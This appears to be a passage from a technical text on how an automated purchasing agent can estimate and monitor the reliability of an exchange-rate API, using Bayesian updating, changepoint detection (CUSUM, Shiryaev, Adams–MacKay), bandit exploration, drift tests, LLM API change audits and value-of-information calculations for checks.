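Without a second source, an agent can still ask whether a report fits what it believes, and trust the source less if it doesn't. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning in the setting of testimony. In a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, set out in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose answers have no connection with the truth. If h is the prior probability of the claim, ρ the prior probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that a randomiser says yes, then after one yes

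probability that the source is reliable = hρ / (hρ + a(1 − ρ))

Suppose the agent asks the API only whether the currency has collapsed. It thinks a collapse is 1% likely (h = 0.01), puts its trust in the API at 90% (ρ = 0.9), and assumes that a randomiser would say yes half the time (a = 0.5). One yes cuts its trust from 90% to 15% and raises its belief in a collapse from 1% to 16%. Both changes are reasonable. If the agent had already thought a collapse was 90% likely, the same answer would have raised its trust to 94%.

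The problem begins with the next report. The table shows the agent's trust in the source, or in each source if there are several, as more yes answers arrive.

| Yes answers | From separate, independent sources | From one source, weighed together | From one source, updated step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 93% | 42% | 2% |

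When separate sources make the same surprising claim, trust in them falls and then recovers as more of them agree, because sources answering at random would be unlikely to match. *The impact of partial source dependence on belief and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) compared people's judgments with this U-shaped prediction, including cases where the sources shared a background and so were only partly independent.

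The last column shows what happens if the agent stores a belief and a trust score after each report and treats them as independent when the next report arrives. The two are linked, because once the API has reported a collapse, it can be reliable only if the currency has collapsed. An agent that forgets this link repeatedly penalizes the source for the same surprise. If the collapse is real, three correct reports leave the agent with 2% trust in an accurate source and 23% belief in a true claim. The agent may then switch to a source whose stale rate fits its belief that the currency probably hasn't collapsed.

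Weighing the reports together avoids this error, but trust recovers to 42% only if we assume that a broken source answers at random. If a broken API would instead repeat its first answer, the second and third answers would add no evidence and trust would stay at 15%.

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) tested such strategies in simulations. An agent received ten reports on one claim from a source of unknown quality. It began by expecting about two thirds of them to be correct, and revised its trust according to how well each report matched its current belief. On average, its final beliefs were hardly more accurate than those of an agent that kept its trust fixed at 66%. It also failed to recognise sources that were usually wrong, because an agent with no other information about the claim can't distinguish a source that consistently reports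 the truth from one that consistently reports the opposite.

A good reply to this criticism is that agreement is sometimes the only evidence available. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, a simulation model, gives the example of a criminal trial, where a court must assess witnesses without ever learning for certain what happened. A witness who claims that the earth is flat should lose a lot of credibility, even if nobody in the room has measured the earth. The strategy helps when background knowledge is accurate enough, but it fails when conditions are poor. People seem to use it too. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that the content of a message affects how reliable its source appears, as well as the other way round.

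The 80% figure for a fault in the API is a judgment of this kind, since it depends on a belief that real falls of 40% are rare. The agent can reasonably use that figure to hold back a payment, but it should not record the report as an API error unless other evidence contradicts the report. Otherwise, the API's record would measure how often the API agreed with the agent.

### Noise and change

Two terms from brain research are useful for describing surprises. Expected uncertainty comes from known variability, as when a cue is known to be wrong one time in five. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the situation itself changes and the old expectations no longer hold. Dayan and Yu drew this distinction in *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* (2002). *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) developed it into a theory in which the brain chemical acetylcholine signals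 expected uncertainty and another, norepinephrine, signals unexpected uncertainty.

The biological half of the theory is unsettled. A 2016 drug study, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty*, linked norepinephrine to learning about unexpected changes and acetylcholine to telling chance fluctuations from a change of context. But Dahan (2022), in *Acetylcholine in amygdala does not encode outcome uncertainty*, called direct evidence for the acetylcholine claim scarce and did not find the uncertainty signal in the amygdala.

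The distinction matters for an agent regardless of the chemistry, because the more errors it expects from a source, the less it can learn from one error. In the earlier calculations, where the API was normally wrong 1% of the time, an error multiplied the odds of a change by 40. If the API were normally wrong 20% of the time, the same error would only double them.

An agent often has to learn how noisy a source is while also learning how fast the world changes. Piray and Daw (2021) address this problem in *A Model for Learning Based on the Joint Estimation of Stochasticity and Volatility*. They call noise in the individual observations stochasticity and movement in the underlying quantity volatility. Both make readings vary, but volatility calls for a higher learning rate and stochasticity for a lower one. A learner that doesn't allow for stochasticity will mistake it for volatility and adjust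 its estimate too much after each error.

What separates the two is whether a jump lasts. Let the true rate move by a random step with variance v between readings, and let each reading contain a fresh error with variance s. The change from one reading to the next then has variance v + 2s, and the correlation between one change and the next is

−s / (v + 2s)

If all the variation is noise, this correlation is −0.5, because a reading that is too high is usually followed by a lower one. If all of it is real movement, the correlation is zero.

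| v | s | Variance of changes | Correlation of successive changes | Best long-run learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

All three sources in the table look equally jumpy, but an agent should rely fully on the latest reading from the first and almost ignore the latest reading from the last. This method would have caught the error in the won feed, whose price kept jumping up and coming back, but it can't identify an error that persists. If the API starts quoting every rate 40% too low and keeps doing so, the readings show one lasting drop, just as they would after a real collapse. The frozen LUNA price is even harder to detect because it shows no noise or movement, so the market would look calm from those figures alone.

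### What breaks the tie

To tell a lasting error from a lasting change in the world, the agent needs evidence that only one of them would affect. A second source can provide this if its errors have different causes, so the operator should check where each provider gets its data before treating it as independent. For the purchasing agent, a quote from the company's bank may be more useful than three more exchange-rate APIs, because the bank has to sell the currency at the price it quotes.

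The next official rate or the supplier's confirmation will usually show whether the reported rate was right, unless the supplier looked it up in the same faulty feed. The company can find out sooner by converting $100, which would buy about 833 units of the currency at $0.12 each but only 500 at $0.20. It is also useful to record how such cases turn out, because that is the only way to learn whether 0.0005 and 0.002 were sensible estimates.

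The agent can also ask the API a question it can already answer, such as the rate on a date for which the company has a bank statement. Suppose 60% of the faults that could produce a false fall also corrupt old rates, and a healthy API answers correctly 99% of the time. A wrong answer then raises the probability of a fault from 80% to 99.6%. A right answer lowers it only to about 62%, because the live feed may have failed while the archive is intact. These checks are therefore better at confirming a fault than at ruling one out. They work best when they use the same part of the service as the suspicious report.

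Finally, some relationships have to hold whatever the market does. If the currency is worth $0.12 and the euro $1.10, the currency must be worth about €0.109. If the API still gives €0.182, at least one of its three rates is wrong. Consistent rates can also be wrong, because the provider may calculate all of them from the same bad number. The agent can check accounts in a similar way, since the payments it has recorded must match the money that left the bank.

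These constraints differ from limits on what seems plausible. Exchange rates between three currencies must agree, apart from small trading costs, even in a crisis, but nothing required LUNA to stay above $0.10. If an operator programs a plausibility limit as if it could never be broken, the program will reject true reports for as long as the limit is wrong.

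## How quickly can a change in reliability be detected?

Suppose the purchasing agent checks some of the API's exchange rates against bank statements and so learns for certain whether those rates were right. It still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. If the rule requires very little evidence, the agent will raise false alarms, but requiring a lot will let many wrong payments through first.

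### Adding up the evidence

The control charts that Walter Shewhart introduced in factories raised an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside preset limits. For the exchange-rate API, that would mean an alarm at every wrong rate. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 40%, the alarm comes after 2.5 checks on average, but a healthy API also sets it off about once every 100 checks. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a method that also uses past measurements, which *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes as more efficient. The method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

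new score = max(0, old score + ln(likelihood ratio))

The likelihood ratio again compares the bad regime with the good one, and the logarithm lets the agent add evidence instead of multiplying odds. A wrong rate adds ln(0.40/0.01), or 3.69, to the score, and a correct rate adds ln(0.60/0.99), or −0.50. The agent raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, keeps false alarms at least 10,000 checks apart on average.

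In the following run, the API's accuracy drops to 60% just after check 10.

| Check | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | 3.69 |
| 3 to 9 | All correct | Falls to 0.18 |
| 10 | Correct | 0 |
| 11 | Correct | 0 |
| 12 | Wrong | 3.69 |
| 13 | Correct | 3.19 |
| 14 | Correct | 2.69 |
| 15 | Wrong | 6.38 |
| 16 | Correct | 5.88 |
| 17 | Wrong | 9.56 (alarm) |

The isolated error at check 2 has no lasting effect, while the three errors close together at the end set off the alarm seven checks after the change.

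The method is fast because the score can't fall below zero. Without that limit, 10,000 checks of a healthy API would take the score to about −4,600, and after the API became unreliable, the score would need about 3,900 checks to climb back to zero. A plain count of successes and failures is slow to detect a change for the same reason.

### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes how he formalized the problem in 1971. Among all rules whose false alarms are on average at least a chosen time apart, he looked for the one with the shortest expected delay in the worst case, taking into account both when the change happens and the results before it. For CUSUM, the worst time for a change is when the score is at zero. Lorden proved that CUSUM's delay is close to the best possible when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides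 proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard.

The delay is roughly

average delay ≈ ln(average number of checks between false alarms) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two regimes, which measures how much evidence of the change an average check provides once the change has happened. For the drop to 60% accuracy, 40% of checks add 3.69 and 60% subtract 0.50, so D is about 1.18. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to the point where a language model's answer starts to go wrong, explains the formula intuitively by saying that the detector must collect a fixed amount of evidence before it may raise an alarm, and collects D per observation on average.

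The table applies the formula to a large and a small change, with one false alarm per 10,000 checks.

| Error rate rises from 1% to | D | Checks until the alarm | Calls, if the agent checks 1 in 20 | Extra wrong payments by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.18 | About 8 | About 160 | About 60 |
| 3% | 0.013 | About 700 | About 14,000 | About 280 |

At 1,000 invoices a month, the agent would detect the large change in about five days and the small one in 14 months. The small change would therefore cause more wrong payments before the agent detects it, even though each payment is much less likely to be wrong.

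The formula is most accurate when false alarms are extremely rare, and it overestimates how long the small change takes to detect. A CUSUM tuned to exactly this change needs about 270 checks, or 5,400 calls, to detect it, which still leaves errors undetected for more than five months. Its score moves so slowly that it has few separate chances to cross the threshold by accident. A threshold of about 4 is therefore enough to keep false alarms 10,000 checks apart.

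The delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about two checks to the delay for the large change, but about 175 for the small one. The company should also count false alarms in calendar time. If the agent checks one call in 20, one false alarm per 10,000 checks means more than 16 years between false alarms. Accepting one every 20 months would shorten the delay by about a quarter, according to the formula.

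A change that affects only some calls also takes much longer to detect. If the provider sends a tenth of its traffic to a backend with 60% accuracy, the overall error rate rises to 4.9%. The formula then gives a delay of about 230 checks, roughly 30 times as long as for a complete switch.

Shiryaev studied the Bayesian version of the problem, in which the agent knows the hazard rate. His rule raises an alarm when the probability that a change has already happened passes a threshold. The hidden-state model described earlier calculates this probability. With a threshold of 95% and a hazard rate of 0.001, the agent would raise an alarm after three errors in a row, but not after two. If the model's assumptions are right, at most 5% of these alarms are false. CUSUM doesn't require a hazard rate, which helps when the operator has little basis for choosing one.

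### When the new error rate is unknown

Both methods require an assumption about the bad regime, and a wrong one can make detection slow or unlikely. When a CUSUM is tuned to a 40% error rate, its score tends to fall whenever the true error rate is below about 12%, so it would almost never detect a rise to 3%. A CUSUM tuned to 3% does detect a jump to 40%, but with the same threshold it takes about 22 checks instead of 8. The operator can run both CUSUMs on the same checks with almost no extra work, although this can nearly double the number of false alarms.

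Another solution is to estimate the new error rate along with the time of the change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) does this by tracking the run length, the number of observations since the last change. The agent doesn't know the run length, so it keeps a probability for every possible value, together with a count of the correct and wrong reports that a run of that length would contain. After each check, it does the following:

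1. It multiplies the probability of each run length by how likely the new result was, given that run's own count.
2. It assigns a share of each probability, equal to the hazard rate, to the possibility that a new run starts now. The rest goes to the possibility that the old run continues and is one report longer.
3. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and adds the new result to the counts.

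The agent predicts the next report by taking a weighted average over all the run lengths, as in the model of human learning described earlier.

Suppose the agent has checked 1,000 rates and found ten wrong, with the errors spread evenly and the last 50 rates all correct. It assumes a hazard rate of 0.001 and treats every reliability as equally plausible after a change. One new error raises the probability of a recent change to about 8%, a second in a row to about 79%, and a third to over 99%. The two-regime model gave almost the same figures (9%, 80% and 99%), but it required the bad regime's accuracy, 60%, as an input.

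The methods differ more in what they predict next. After the three errors, the two-regime model gives the next report a weight of 60%. The run-length method gives it about 25%, because most of its data from the new regime are errors. Further checks will bring this estimate close to the true accuracy. The run-length method also shows roughly when the change happened, so the company can tell which past payments to review. The hazard rate can also depend on the run length, which suits a provider that updates its software every three months.

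Because the method considers every possible new error rate, it will usually detect a change more slowly than a CUSUM tuned to the rate that actually occurs. The number of run lengths it tracks also grows with every check, although Adams and MacKay note that a program can discard the very improbable ones.

### Sources the agent has stopped using

So far, the agent has had only one API to watch. If it can choose between several, it collects evidence only about the ones it uses, so it gets none about whether a provider it has dropped has recovered.

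This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the result of the one it chose. The bandit is non-stationary if the options can change over time. Chen and colleagues list calling tools and choosing between models among the uses of bandit algorithms in language-model systems, so an agent may already use one to decide which source to call.

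Two common remedies are discounting, which works like the forgetting factor, and a sliding window, which uses only recent results, such as the last 200 calls. Both help the agent notice when its current source gets worse. They do less for a source it has dropped. As old failures lose weight or leave the window, the Beta estimate for that source returns to its starting value of 50%, but an agent that always picks the source with the highest estimate still won't try it again while the alternative scores 99%.

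Forced exploration deals with this directly by making the agent try every source from time to time. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with an ordinary bandit algorithm and a change detector. With four sources and an exploration rate of 4%, for example, the agent would call each source once, let the algorithm choose the next 96 calls, and then repeat the cycle. The detector checks the results of the forced calls. When it finds a change in any source, the agent discards what it has learned about all of them.

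Gerogiannis and colleagues tried this combination on nine kinds of bandit problem, and it did better than earlier methods in all of them, in simulations and tests on real data. Their theoretical guarantee holds only when changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart. The complete restart also seems wasteful for a purchasing agent, since a fault at one exchange-rate provider is little evidence of how reliable an unrelated one is.

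Detecting a recovery takes longer than detecting a failure of the same size. In a test for a return from 60% to 99% accuracy, each correct report adds only 0.50 to the score. D is then 0.46, and the formula gives a delay of about 20 checks, compared with 8 for the failure. If the agent sends one call in 100 to the provider it dropped, it needs about 2,000 calls in total, or two months, to detect the recovery.

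Unlike the agent in a standard bandit problem, which must accept the result of whatever it tries, the purchasing agent can test the doubtful API without acting on its answer. It can request a rate from the API, compare it with a bank statement, and still pay the supplier at the other provider's rate. Exploration then requires only the extra call and the check.

### Monitoring without confirmed answers

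Checks are expensive, so operators also run automatic tests on every reply. These tests show only whether a rate looks normal, not whether it is right.

| Test | What it examines | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Whether the reply has the expected fields and data types | The provider renames the field "rate" | The field keeps its name but changes its meaning |
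| Range | Whether the value lies within set limits | Dollars per ringgit replace ringgit per dollar, so 4.70 becomes 0.21 | The same switch for a currency worth 97 cents, which moves the figure by only 6% |
| Freshness | How old the data is, judged by its timestamp or by whether it still changes | A cache stops refreshing | The API puts a new timestamp on old data |
| Distribution | Whether a batch of replies looks like earlier batches | Many currencies stop moving at once | Small errors in both directions that cancel out |

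Distribution tests need a measure of how different two batches are. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), commercial tools for monitoring language models have settled on two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits continuous quantities such as exchange rates. For every possible value, it compares the share of each batch that lies at or below that value, and it reports the largest gap. The Population Stability Index suits categories:

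index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 48% of the API's rates normally rise from one day to the next, 48% fall and 4% stay the same. A cache fault then freezes three-eighths of the currencies, so that 30% rise, 30% fall and 40% stay the same. The index rises from near zero to about 1.0, without the agent having to confirm any rates. However, a public holiday that closed many currency markets could produce the same pattern.

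If wrong exchange rates pass a test exactly as often as correct ones, D is zero and the test can never detect the change. An API that ignores the invoice date and returns today's rate can pass all four tests, because today's rate is well-formed, plausible and fresh. The official rate in a country with currency controls also passes them.

*RADE* (2026) describes a similar gap in the testing of language-model systems. It proposes sending the same requests to the old and new versions of a system and counting how often the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to abstaining. This count misses changes from a right answer to a wrong one, since both are answers, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

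### Silent changes in language-model APIs

A source may itself be a language model. Many of its answers have no single correct wording, and it can answer the same question in different ways even when it hasn't changed. The standard way to detect a change is therefore to send the same prompts repeatedly and test whether the pattern of answers has shifted.

The cheapest method uses log probabilities. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour, requested one token in reply, and tested whether the average log probabilities had changed.

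The first test of this method used five small models, deliberately altered to different degrees. The method had an AUC (the probability that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one) of 0.915, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring with this method would cost $0.14 a year. Repeatedly running a set of algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332 a year.

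They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (specific models at specific providers) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, but it was 2.2 at Fireworks and zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints. These figures could help an operator choose a hazard rate, but no provider confirmed a change, and a change in a model's outputs does not necessarily make its answers less accurate. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

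*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output, because even a slight change to the model can break the tie. To find these prompts, the researchers send random ones three times each, at the setting that makes the output least random, and keep those that produce more than one answer. Each later test sends five of the kept prompts three times each. With hourly tests, the method scored an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while the best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost.

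A trial on 53 commercial endpoints found lasting changes at eight within 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other changes have weaker support or none, so it is hard to say how many were real.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses many more requests. It sends 800 short requests to build each "fingerprint" of an endpoint, and measures how far the answers have moved from the original fingerprint. Like CUSUM, it accumulates evidence over time. It took one fingerprint to detect a new model family, a new version, different serving software or a compressed copy of the model. It took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a small reduction in temperature,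 the setting that controls randomness. In December 2025, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

None of these methods measures whether the answers have become worse. A hardware switch may alter the wording of an answer without affecting its accuracy, so an alarm is mainly a reason to check more of the model's answers. The tests can also miss a change that doesn't affect the answers to their prompts, such as a new limit on the length of answers.

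Changes that affect only some requests are also a particular problem for detection. At their peak, the infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for providers that answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. The user needs a copy of the advertised model, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4.1. The user runs that copy to calculate how surprising each of the API's answers would be if the advertised model had written it. The test first adjusts for settings such as temperature, which shift how surprising all the answers are, and then counts the answers that remain very surprising.

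An audit uses 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in total, and a few minutes of computing on the user's own hardware. On 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When the main substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and the settings. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same conditions, detected no substitution in the settings where the company compared them.

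Repeating a weak audit can help. If one audit has a 33% chance of detecting the substitution, three separate audits have about a 70% chance of detecting it at least once, although false alarms also become nearly three times as likely. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform, the test never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found such tests unreliable when the substitution is subtle.

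## How much is a check worth?

The detection methods described so far take the number of checks as given, so someone still has to decide how many to run and which payments to check. The value of a check depends on what the agent would do without it.

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to pay a large invoice. If it pays at a wrong exchange rate, the company loses L = $1,000. If it holds the payment for a person to sort out, staff time and late fees cost K = $20, whether or not the rate was right. If the rate is wrong with probability p, paying costs pL on average and holding costs K. An agent that can't check will choose the cheaper option, which costs min(pL, K).

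A perfect check shows whether the rate is right. If it is, the agent pays and loses nothing. If it isn't, the agent takes the cheaper of L and K. The average cost is then p × min(L, K), so

value of a perfect check = min(pL, K) − p × min(L, K)

| Probability that the rate is wrong | Cost without a check | Cost with a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 (pay) | $0.20 | $9.80 |
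| 2% | $20 (pay or hold) | $0.40 | $19.60 |
| 40% | $20 (hold) | $8 | $12 |
| 95% | $20 (hold) | $19 | $1 |

Without the check, the agent would pay at 1% and hold the payment at 40%. The check is valuable at 1% because it stops the occasional bad payment, and at 40% because it releases the good ones. Its value peaks at p = K/L, here 2%, where paying and holding cost the same. At 50%, where the agent is least certain about the rate, the check is worth only $10.

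On a small invoice with L = $10, the check is worth nothing at any p. The agent would pay even if it knew the rate was wrong, because holding the payment costs $20 and the error would lose only $10. Checking is therefore most useful when the source is in doubt and the result could change what the agent does.

A check that also supplies the right rate, such as a quote from the company's bank, is worth more because the agent can correct the payment instead of holding it. The check then saves the full min(pL, K), which is $4 on the small invoice at p = 40%.

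The agent should buy a check only if its value exceeds its price. For the large invoice, a perfect check that costs $5 and shows only whether the rate is right is worth buying when p is between about 0.5% and 75%. The agent can use the source's recent record to estimate where p falls in that range. In the earlier hidden-state model, the check is worth about $11 after a long run without errors. One error raises that to $19, but a second in a row lowers it to $13.50 and a third to $12, because by then holding the payment is fairly safe even without a check.

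Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, warn against scoring a check by how much it reduces the expected loss from the planned action. At p = 1%, paying the large invoice has an expected loss of $10. After a perfect check, the expected loss from paying is $0 in 99% of cases and $1,000 in 1%, which still averages $10. An agent that used this score would never buy a check. They credit Ronald Howard (1966) with the principle that information has value only if it can change a decision.

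### When the check can be wrong

Now suppose the check gives the right verdict with probability r, whether the rate is right or wrong. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the rate is wrong after each verdict:

after a pass: p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

after a fail: pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

With p = 1% and r = 90%, a pass lowers the probability that the rate is wrong to 0.11%, and a fail raises it to only 8.3%, because most rates that fail the check are correct. The next table compares this check with a perfect one for the large invoice.

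| Probability that the rate is wrong | Value of a perfect check | Value of a check with r = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1.96 | $0 |
| 1% | $9.80 | $6.84 |
| 2% | $19.60 | $15.68 |
| 5% | $19.00 | $12.20 |
| 10% | $18.00 | $6.40 |
| 40% | $12.00 | $0 |

In the bad regime, where the error rate is 40%, the imperfect check is useless because the agent would hold the payment whatever the verdict. A rate that passed would still be wrong 6.9% of the time, so paying would cost $69 on average, against $20 for holding. To keep paying invoices, the agent needs a better check or another source.

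Wang and colleagues fix p and vary the loss instead. They study agents that act on stored memories, such as a shipping address saved 60 days ago. An agent might reasonably use that address without checking to send routine documents, but not to send something valuable. The same reasoning applies to an API's reports. A check can change the decision only if L lies between K divided by the probability after a fail and K divided by the probability after a pass. With p = 1%, r = 90% and K = $20, these limits are $240 and $17,840. A price of $2 for the check narrows them, which leaves three regions:

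| Loss from a wrong payment | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about $460 | Pay without checking |
| About $460 to $15,800 | Check, and pay only after a pass |
| Above about $15,800 | Hold without checking |

The need for checking therefore rises with the stakes and then disappears, because above the upper limit paying is too risky even if the check passes. With a perfect check, there is no upper limit as long as the check costs less than (1 − p)K, here $19.80. The limit also depends on the assumption that holding a payment always costs $20. If paying $200,000 late costs more than paying $2,000 late, checking remains worthwhile for larger sums.

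Two weak checks can be worth buying together even when an agent that values each one separately would buy neither. At L = $20,000, a single pass from the 90% check leaves an expected loss of about $22, so the agent would still hold the payment. Two passes from independent checks reduce the expected loss to about $2.50, and the agent can pay. If it buys the second check only after the first passes, the pair costs $3.78 on average and saves about $14.

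Wang and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they tuned AMV-Guard, a program that decides whether an agent should check a memory, act on it or abstain. They tested it on simulated tools for sending messages and changing device settings, after altering many of the facts in the agent's memory. At the settings they chose, AMV-Guard let through only 17% of the safe actions when it estimated the value of checks one at a time. When it could also look two checks ahead, it let through all of them. It let through no harmful actions in either case, but its average use of checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21 cost units.

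In the main test, AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than a version that chose all its checks in advance instead of reconsidering after each result. Outdated memories never led either version to approve a harmful action. However, AMV-Guard approved an action in only 44% of cases, and 7% of all runs still ended in harm because the agent had planned the wrong action.

A separate experiment changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium-loss ones and 63% of the high-loss ones. At the high level, it approved no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the loss approved them in 64% of cases. At the medium level, both versions approved them in 64% of cases.

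The results were weaker in a second simulated environment, where the researchers could transfer only the core of the method. This reduced method spent 21% less on checks than the version with fixed choices, but it completed 28% of tasks, compared with 30.5% for the fixed version, and 7.9% of the cases it judged ended in a harmful action.

### Checking to find out whether the source has changed

So far, a check has affected only one payment. But checking today's rate also provides evidence about tomorrow's, so a check can be worth buying even when it costs more than it's worth for today's payment alone.

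Factories have long faced a similar choice about parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed an all-or-none rule, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains with examples from his book *Out of the Crisis*. The break-even share of bad parts is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. Under the rule, a factory inspects no parts if the share of bad ones is below this level and every part if it is above. One company paid $0.30 to test each circuit for its televisions, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair, so the break-even share was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. By testing all of them, the company wasted almost $0.30 per circuit, or $17.76 per television.

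Suppose a wrong rate on an ordinary invoice costs $100, and a check that also supplies the right rate costs $5. A check then breaks even when the API is wrong 5% of the time. If the error rate is 1%, a check saves $1 on average, less than it costs, so under Deming's rule the company should check nothing. If the error rate rises to 40%, a check saves $40 on average and the company should check everything. But a company that checks nothing won't find out that the error rate has risen.

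Deming's rule assumes that the error rate is known and stable. Statisticians say such a process is in statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman's *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* defines as a constant probability of a defect and independence between items. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that the supplier's process is in control, but the rule doesn't specify how often that is.

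In 1943 Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone system published a plan that keeps testing the source. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Check every item until i in a row are good.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items. As soon as one of these is bad, return to step 1.

If the error rate p is constant, the long-run share of items checked is

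f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

The table applies the plan to the exchange-rate API with i = 50 and f = 0.05, assuming the agent corrects every wrong rate it finds.

| API's error rate | Share of calls checked | Share of payments still made at a wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 19% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 41% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.9% |
| 40% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

The agent doesn't need to know the error rate, because the results of the checks determine how much it checks. The share of wrong payments peaks at about 3%, when the API is bad enough to do damage but still often gives 50 correct rates in a row.

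Whether the plan is worth its cost depends on how often the API changes. At a 1% error rate and 1,000 invoices a month, the agent makes about 80 checks for $400 and avoids about $80 in losses, a net cost of $320 a month. Without the plan, if the error rate jumps to 40% and the company learns of the problem from complaints a month later, it loses $40,000. With the plan, the agent makes an average of 19 wrong payments, costing $1,900, before a check finds an error. It then checks nearly everything for the rest of the month, for about $4,800. The plan saves about $33,000 per change, which averages about $1,400 a month if the API changes once in two years, but less than $300 if it changes once in ten. The plan breaks even if the API changes about once in nine years.

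One weakness of Dodge's plan is that, at a 1% error rate, it sends the agent back to full checking about once every 2,000 calls even though nothing has changed. Dodge and Torrey later proposed a version that checks the next four items after an error and returns to full checking if any of them is bad. At least one of the four is bad 4% of the time when the error rate is 1%, and 87% of the time when it is 40%. If all four are good, sampling continues, but another error soon afterwards still triggers full checking. This version relies on clustered errors being much stronger evidence of a change than isolated ones.

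The 3% ceiling depends on the error rate staying constant. Hryniewicz also reports the worst case without that assumption, in which an "evil demon" knows which stage the inspector is in and makes every rate correct during full checking and every rate wrong during sampling. With i = 50 and f = 0.05, the company would pay 27% of its invoices at a wrong rate. A sudden jump from a low error rate to a high one is a much more realistic model of an ordinary fault.

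A sampling plan can guarantee a long-run average quality and still leave long runs of bad items. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, described plans whose average held even for an unstable process, but noted that a demon choosing where to put the defects could still make the quality very uneven. For processes that swing between good and bad, he suggested two sampling rates, one strict and one reduced. Other statisticians developed plans that lower the rate further as the record improves. For the purchasing agent, lowering f from 5% to 2.5% roughly halves the cost of routine sampling but raises the average number of wrong payments before the first discovery from 19 to 39.

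### Sharing a budget between checks

An agent with many payments to make and several ways to check them may not be able to afford every worthwhile check. It should then start with those that provide the most value per dollar. Suppose it has $10 left for the day and can check any of these large invoices:

| Invoice | Probability that the rate is wrong | Value of the check | Price | Value per dollar |
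|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $19.60 | $10 | $1.96 |
| B | 1% | $9.80 | $2 | $4.90 |
| C | 40% | $12.00 | $4 | $3.00 |

The check on A has the highest value but uses the whole budget. B and C together provide $21.80 in value for $6. The rule can fail when single checks take up a large part of the budget. With a $12 budget, it still selects B and C and leaves $6 unspent, although A and B together would provide $29.40. This matters little when each check costs only a small part of the budget.

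The values in such a list sometimes depend on one another. If ten large invoices use the same currency and date, one check of the rate protects all of them, and a $2 check can be worth $98 instead of $9.80. Checking a rate again just after the bank has confirmed it adds almost nothing. The agent should therefore recalculate the values after each result. It should also add the value of learning about the source, which is higher for a currency it will use hundreds of times next month than for one it will never use again.

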